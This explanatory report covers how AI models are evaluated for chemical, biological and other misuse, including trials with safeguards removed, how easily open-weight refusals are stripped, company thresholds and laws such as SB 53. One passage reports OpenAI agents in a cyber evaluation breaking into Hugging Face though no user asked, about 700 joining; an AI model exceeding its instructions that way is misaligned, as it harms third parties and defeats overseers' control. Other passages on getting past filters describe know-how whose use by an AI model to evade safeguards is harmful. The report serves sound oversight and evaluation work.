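Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and rarely found results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested versions it called "low-refusal", but didn't say how often they still refused and didn't report results with safeguards on. Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on, although customers could fine-tune versions of that model without restrictions on the training data. Meta said in one sentence that it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and didn't say which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation.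 Outside evaluators mostly tested the public versions of models, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

A detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards might help an attacker choose a target. Bowen and colleagues would allow companies to publish only whether a model crossed a stated threshold and to give the full results to government bodies. They also want a common definition of the unrestricted model, which at a minimum should comply with every request it can fulfil. Some developers train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they have no earlier version without refusals and would have to build one for the test.

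### How developers' claims changed in 2025

According to Stein-Perlman, the leading companies said until May 2025 that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous biological abilities. That month, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out such an ability in Claude Opus 4. OpenAI changed its argument in July for ChatGPT Agent, as did Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI for Grok 4 in August. All four now said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, and that safeguards would prevent this.

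OpenAI had announced the change in advance. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI's plan for that stage included training models to handle dual-use questions, monitoring use, having experts attack its safeguards and securing its systems.

Part of this shift may have been a correction. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies had never shown that their previous models lacked dangerous abilities. The change in their claims is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the models improved in those months.

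It does change the evidence a developer owes the public. "The model can't do this" is a claim about ability, which a capability evaluation can test. "The safeguards will stop it" requires proof that filters resist a determined attacker, that the company applies them everywhere it offers the model, and that nobody can steal the weights. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence about their filters, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. xAI said that Grok 4 refused nearly all harmful requests, but he reports that it did not refuse direct questions about making a known nerve agent. (He allows that xAI may have kept its filters narrow on purpose.)

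On theft, he found Anthropic's claim to resist organised criminals adequate if true, but noted that the claim did not cover many employees with access to the company's systems. He called xAI's security claim very implausible. These are one critic's judgements from August 2025, when the companies had only just begun to rely on safeguards. Anthropic's cases from 2026 showed that filters built to stop beginners could let trained scientists through.

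### When anyone can remove the safeguards

The claim that safeguards will prevent misuse is much weaker for an open-weight model. Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that such safeguards are cheap and easy to remove, and judged the open models it tested quite comparable in ability to the leading models. Guerra says many capable actors could obtain a capable model and strip its refusals. Researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, but she thinks it's unclear whether they will succeed. She adds that hosted models aren't free of tampering either.

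Her team's judgement is less reassuring than Marshall and colleagues', who say open models still trail the best hosted ones. If open models have caught up, withholding another achieves less.

For an open-weight release, evaluators should therefore base the risk estimate on the model without its refusals. Tests of the model as released still show what a careless or unskilled user would encounter. Beam's refusals on BioTIER matter for that user, but not for someone who has removed them. Evaluators also need to ask what further training could add. For example, a test of the academic DNA model before its release would have missed what it gained within weeks, when other scientists trained it further.

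*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's recommendations for evaluating such models, and most met none. Paskov and colleagues attribute this to evaluation practices designed largely for hosted models. Government testing may not make up for the missing evaluations. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the US government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, including Reflection AI's.

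A better trial of Beam would need four groups, all with internet access. The first would have no model, the second would have Kimi K3 with its refusals removed, the third would have Beam with its refusals removed, and the fourth would have Beam as released. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much Beam helps in total, and comparing the second and third would show how much more it helps than Kimi K3. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much Beam's refusals reduce that help while they remain in place. Detecting a small difference between Beam and Kimi K3 would take many more people than detecting a doubling relative to the internet alone.

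## What laws and company policies require to be tested, and which harms fall outside

A developer's safety policy usually guides which attacker and comparison its tests use. The policy contains thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger protection, and evaluators test whether a model has crossed them. Laws and official guidance add their own definitions of the harms that matter. Nearly all of these texts treat weapons that could kill many people as a central concern, and critics object that other harms get too little attention as a result.

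### How a threshold chooses the participants

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least roughly as much damage as COVID-19.

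The table compares these with the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The last column is an inference from the wording.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model must add | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help with a known chemical or biological weapon | Trial with beginners |
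| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A replacement for a world-leading specialist | Trial with expert teams |
| OpenAI, High | Someone with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Trial with beginners |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | The ability to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment | Trial with experts; agentic tasks |
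| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Trials at several levels of skill, and an estimate of the harm |

A trial with beginners can't show that a model is below the CB-2 or Critical thresholds, and a trial with experts is a poor test of the CB-1 threshold. A developer that uses both kinds of threshold therefore needs to run both kinds of trial.

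Two of the companies also wrote a baseline into their thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's definition of CB-2 uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixed dates prevent small increases from adding up unnoticed when each looks harmless compared with the last release. They also make trials harder to run, because participants can't easily go back to the internet of 2021, and a search engine without AI features only approximates it.

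The thresholds differ in which weapons they cover. Google DeepMind includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's current policy have no threshold for nuclear or radiological risks. OpenAI's framework leaves them for further research, while Anthropic was still writing thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group in March 2025. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. The same result for a Claude model would cross neither CB-1 nor CB-2. Anthropic might still have to address it in the separate compliance documents where it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's.

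A threshold determines what evaluators have to find out, but they can choose the method. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Evaluators can therefore drop a benchmark once every model passes it, but outsiders can't check in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

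### From helping an expert team to replacing an expert

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's history page that it revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which monitors changes in companies' terms, says the older version concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version concerns whether a model can replace a specialist. The Russian news article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) calls this a loosening, while Anthropic calls it a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models fell short of the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

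That defence doesn't settle the matter, because any model that falls below a company's old threshold will also fall below a higher one. The answer depends on whether some model would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of well-funded teams succeed at a design exercise on their own, 30 percent succeed with the help of a leading specialist, and 20 percent succeed with the model instead. The model quadruples the teams' success rate, which is significant help by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't replace the specialist.

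Claude Mythos 5 may be a real case where the change in wording matters. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the older wording, it would have been harder for the company to argue that the model fell short. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic gave its Fable models wider biological safeguards anyway, and such safeguards are most of what its plan requires at CB-2. The policy also requires the company to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share its recommendations with governments.

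The new wording is also very hard to test statistically. To show that teams with the model do nearly as well as teams with a specialist, evaluators would have to rule out a gap of more than, say, 10 percentage points. If both groups succeed 30 percent of the time, the number of teams needed in each group is about

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 260

Here 1.64 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring the model good enough, and 0.84 to 80 percent power. The trial would need 260 leading specialists, and Anthropic suggests that only hundreds exist worldwide.

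Evaluators therefore look for mistakes that a real specialist wouldn't make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, says the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified Claude Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. Anthropic treats both models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and the more restricted version, Fable 5.1, says the company holds that judgement "with some uncertainty". Looking for these mistakes is a sensible substitute for a trial that can't be run, but it can only rule a capability out, and it will stop being useful once a model no longer makes them.

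The policy's wording also affects which ways of accessing a model evaluators consider. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that attackers won't gain much through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. According to the Russian article, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its biological filters had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and give feedback. About 50,000 contractors held some 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later searched them with a model, which flagged 1,197, and found no clear malicious use. The company's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and an evaluation of the public product's safeguards would have found the filters working.

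### What the laws and official guidance cover

Four official texts say what developers of the most capable models should assess.

| Text | Standing | Deliberate misuse it names | Other harms it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation on a large scale | CBRN accidents, loss of control over a model |
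| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | CBRN weapons | Serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | Voluntary US guidance | Misuse in general, with detailed advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks | None |

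The EU Code requires the most of evaluators. A developer that signs it agrees to assess four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and to evaluate its models for them. The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Mass surveillance could be covered this way, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk. The Code's definition of CBRN risk includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they could do, so developers have reason to run tests with experts as well as beginners.

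SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They choose the tests themselves. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in one of the ways in the table.

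The kind of harm can matter more than its size. A chatbot's expert-level help with a nerve agent that could poison 60 people falls within the definition, but its help planning an attack with conventional explosives that could kill 60 people probably falls outside, because the weapon isn't one of the four kinds and a human is directing the attack. Help with a toxin that could injure 40 people falls outside because too few people would be harmed. Developers may still test for any of these risks.

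SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A developer can therefore use this exclusion if a textbook contains the information, but not merely because a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer. This is stricter than the baseline Reflection AI used for Beam, which was a similar open model. An evaluator who wants evidence relevant to SB 53 would need a comparison group with books and ordinary search.

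New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's SB 53, so a developer that already prepares evidence for SB 53 can probably reuse much of it for New York.

NIST, the US standards agency, limits AI 800-1 to misuse, so the guidance does not cover accidents or harmful acts that nobody requested. The second draft, which is voluntary, advises developers to identify likely attackers and measure marginal risk, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

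None of the four texts specifies how many people a trial should include or how large an effect should count. A trial too small to detect a doubling in beginners' success rate might satisfy any of them, unless a regulator or outside reviewer objects.

### What the government testing bodies do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a narrow brief. When the Department of Commerce renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the department told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour.

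Some biosecurity specialists would narrow the agency's biological work further. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* urges the agency to rank biological risks by their outcomes, identify the capabilities that could lead to the worst ones, and only then build evaluations. The guide criticizes leading companies for running many complex and costly evaluations, which could draw attention to less serious risks. Pannu and colleagues make the same argument for ranking risks, which the guide applies to a public agency with little money.

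Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a wider brief. In a 2026 job advertisement, AISI says its chemical and biological team studies what models can do for scientific research and for misuse, and whether technical safeguards reduce the risk. Other teams study different subjects, and in June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark unrelated to weapons that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

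In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces. The description doesn't mention evaluating AI models for misuse.

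The lab could still reduce the harm from misuse. Faster vaccines would help against an outbreak whether or not a chatbot helped cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of defence, which works outside the model. But the lab still needs to know which kinds of attack are becoming easier, and in Britain it remains mainly AISI's job to tell it.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a result

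Readers can't judge a test result unless the developer discloses the test's scope, whatever a threshold or law requires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting it, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

The standard groups its questions under six headings. The table's right-hand column is an inference about what goes wrong when a report omits the information.

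| Heading | What the report should disclose | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, an example question, and what score would rule danger in or out | Which attacker and which steps the result concerns |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how experts or models graded them, and how well graders agreed | Whether a score reflects the answers or the grader |
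| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in use and the methods used to bring out its ability | Whether a low score means ignorance, refusal or poor prompting |
| Model performance | Averages, uncertainty and the number of runs | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they worked, or why there was none | Whether "better than experts" is a fair claim |
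| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, and any serious disagreement | Whether the developer would have accepted a bad result |

McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on several earlier reviews, conclude that model reports frequently omit basic information about methods. Some give results from private tests with little documentation. Some claim that a model beat the average human without saying how skilled the humans were, and others have no human comparison even where one would be highly relevant. Readers often can't tell whether a poor score came from the model's limits or from a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. Reports that include only results with safeguards on, a practice Bowen and colleagues criticised, add to the confusion.

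Improving a test can make its results harder to interpret. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published benchmark about laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version was probably a better test, but nobody can compare its score with earlier ones unless OpenAI documents the change well, because a guesser has a 25 percent chance on a question with four options and almost none on an open question.

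Full disclosure could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold sensitive details if they show those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. This is a reasonable compromise, though it depends on the third party having the time and freedom to object. Anthropic promises a full external review of a risk report only when the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. A model that reached CB-2 would not trigger the requirement by itself, no matter how many biological details the company redacted.

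STREAM grades how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could earn a high grade by describing a four-participant test in full detail. Its first version also has only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, although missing details matter just as much there. For example, the internet-only group's results are missing for Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview.

The STREAM standard's checklist includes items on what each reported test covers, but none on which harms the developer didn't test for. A report could follow the standard closely without mentioning radiological weapons, surveillance or conventional explosives. Adding a list of the harms that evaluators considered and left out, with reasons, would take little effort and reveal no hazardous detail.

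### The charge that weapons of mass casualty crowd out other harms

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this criticism in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argue that discussion of dual-use AI has focused on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons, while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They point to Israel's use in Gaza of systems such as Lavender, which marks people as possible targets and whose errors can kill civilians.

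They also argue that an adversary could use commercial models for military surveillance. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text that include personal information, and nobody can reliably prevent that information from helping someone identify, track or target people. An armed force that builds its own systems on a commercial model also exposes those systems to new kinds of attack, such as tampering with the training data.

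Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker add that policies designed around CBRN weapons don't fit this danger. For example, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation may miss a smaller model that is good enough to sort surveillance data. They suggest that military systems and personal data may need to stay entirely separate from commercial models.

Much of this harm isn't misuse as the laws and policies above define it. When an army uses a system to select targets, it is using the system as intended, and the use may be lawful. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A red team that plays terrorists would not find this harm. An evaluator would do better to measure how often the system identifies the wrong person.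 This is closer to a usability test, although the people the system harms are not its users.

Conventional terrorism falls into a different gap. Cambridge research from July 2026 examined chatbot use by Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria that has killed thousands of people, mostly with guns and explosives. A chatbot that helped such a group with explosives, recruitment or logistics would not cross a biological threshold, no matter how many people died. A trial of biological uplift is also a poor guide to the danger from this kind of attacker, who already has people, weapons and experience and may need help only with translation or planning.

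Harm that nobody requested is a third case outside the biological frame. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though no user had asked them to. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A misuse evaluation is not designed to detect an agent that exceeds its instructions. The EU Code and SB 53 cover loss of control, and Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems. But these texts mostly concern catastrophic outcomes, and an agent can do considerable damage without killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in losses.

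Anthropic's own investigations support part of the charge. Its September 2026 misuse report covers seven areas of harm, including surveillance, influence operations and conventional weapons, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*. Alongside the five biological cases, it describes six in which people used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons such as firearms, missiles and armed drones, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, whose headline mentions only the biological cases. The six cases show that people have already used Claude for conventional weapons, but not that this is more common than biological misuse, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than a representative sample.

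### Whether budgets and mandates really trade off

The claim that testing for biological weapons crowds out work on other harms is partly about resources. If it is right, evaluators are running these tests with money, staff or authority that would otherwise have gone to that work.

Mandates provide some evidence of this. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. That April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other policies. Both decisions took a subject out of the main tests, but neither shows that biological testing was the reason. The British government also added a team to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so the institute's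 new focus was not limited to hypothetical harms or mass-casualty weapons.

The evidence on money is weaker. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government funding behind AISI at £360 million, while the American center would receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable because the British one has no stated period. Still, a body with $10 million a year probably has to choose which harms to test. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling in beginners' success would occupy hundreds of people for weeks, and the same staff could not also run a large study of surveillance.

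Britain's announcement in October 2026 looks less like a trade-off, because funding rose for several subjects at once. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for the new lab, an extra £120 million for AISI, £130 million for cyber defence, and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, adds 23 million for an institute that studies the economic effects of AI. Neither article lists money for studying military targeting or the surveillance of citizens. That fits the complaint by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker about attention, but it doesn't show that the biosecurity money would otherwise have gone to those subjects. A government may simply be reluctant to pay for research that could embarrass its own armed forces or police.

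To show crowding out properly, a researcher would need to know how much each body spends on each harm and what happened to work on the other harms when biological spending rose. The published totals don't give this detail. Biological testing probably draws less expertise than money away from other harms, since a virologist who writes questions about failed experiments could contribute little to a study of facial recognition.

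Supporters of biological testing can reply that one organisation can test for both biological misuse and other harms. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, for example, covers child safety, mental health, elections, tracking and surveillance, and influence operations, as well as chemical and biological evaluations. To see how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a version with reduced safety training, as it does for weapons.

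In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor did, but it did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Anthropic's policy calls for specific protections if a model's biological abilities cross a threshold, but it has no threshold for surveillance. Anthropic could still respond to a worse result on surveillance, but the policy doesn't specify how bad the result would have to be or what the response would be.

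Anthropic also restricts these uses through its usage policy, which is separate from its policy on catastrophic risk. A revision published on October 8, 2026, which applies from November 12, makes the limits on weapons and surveillance more explicit. According to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), the ban on weapons development now expressly includes arming drones and developing software and components that make a weapon work. The policy also prohibits tracking people without their consent and using Claude to decide whom the police should investigate or arrest. Only testing can show whether the model would help users do these things despite the ban.

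A surveillance threshold would be easier to test than a biological one. Suppose 200 volunteers agree to let evaluators test whether people can identify them from a few old posts and photographs. Investigators without special training would try to identify 100 of them using ordinary search alone and the other 100 using search and the model. If 10 percent of attempts succeed with search alone and 30 percent with the model, U is 3, and the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. Because the volunteers have consented, the evaluators could test the actual task from start to finish instead of a harmless substitute. A developer could decide beforehand what value of U would require new safeguards, just as it can for weapons.

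Military targeting is much harder for outsiders to test, because armed forces keep their systems and data secret. A developer that sells to them could still measure how often its model confuses two people with similar names or misreads an image, and sell the model only if the error rate is acceptable. Only the armed forces could study how soldiers treat a recommendation under pressure. They could run exercises on past cases where the right answer is known, with and without the model, and count the wrong targets that people approved.
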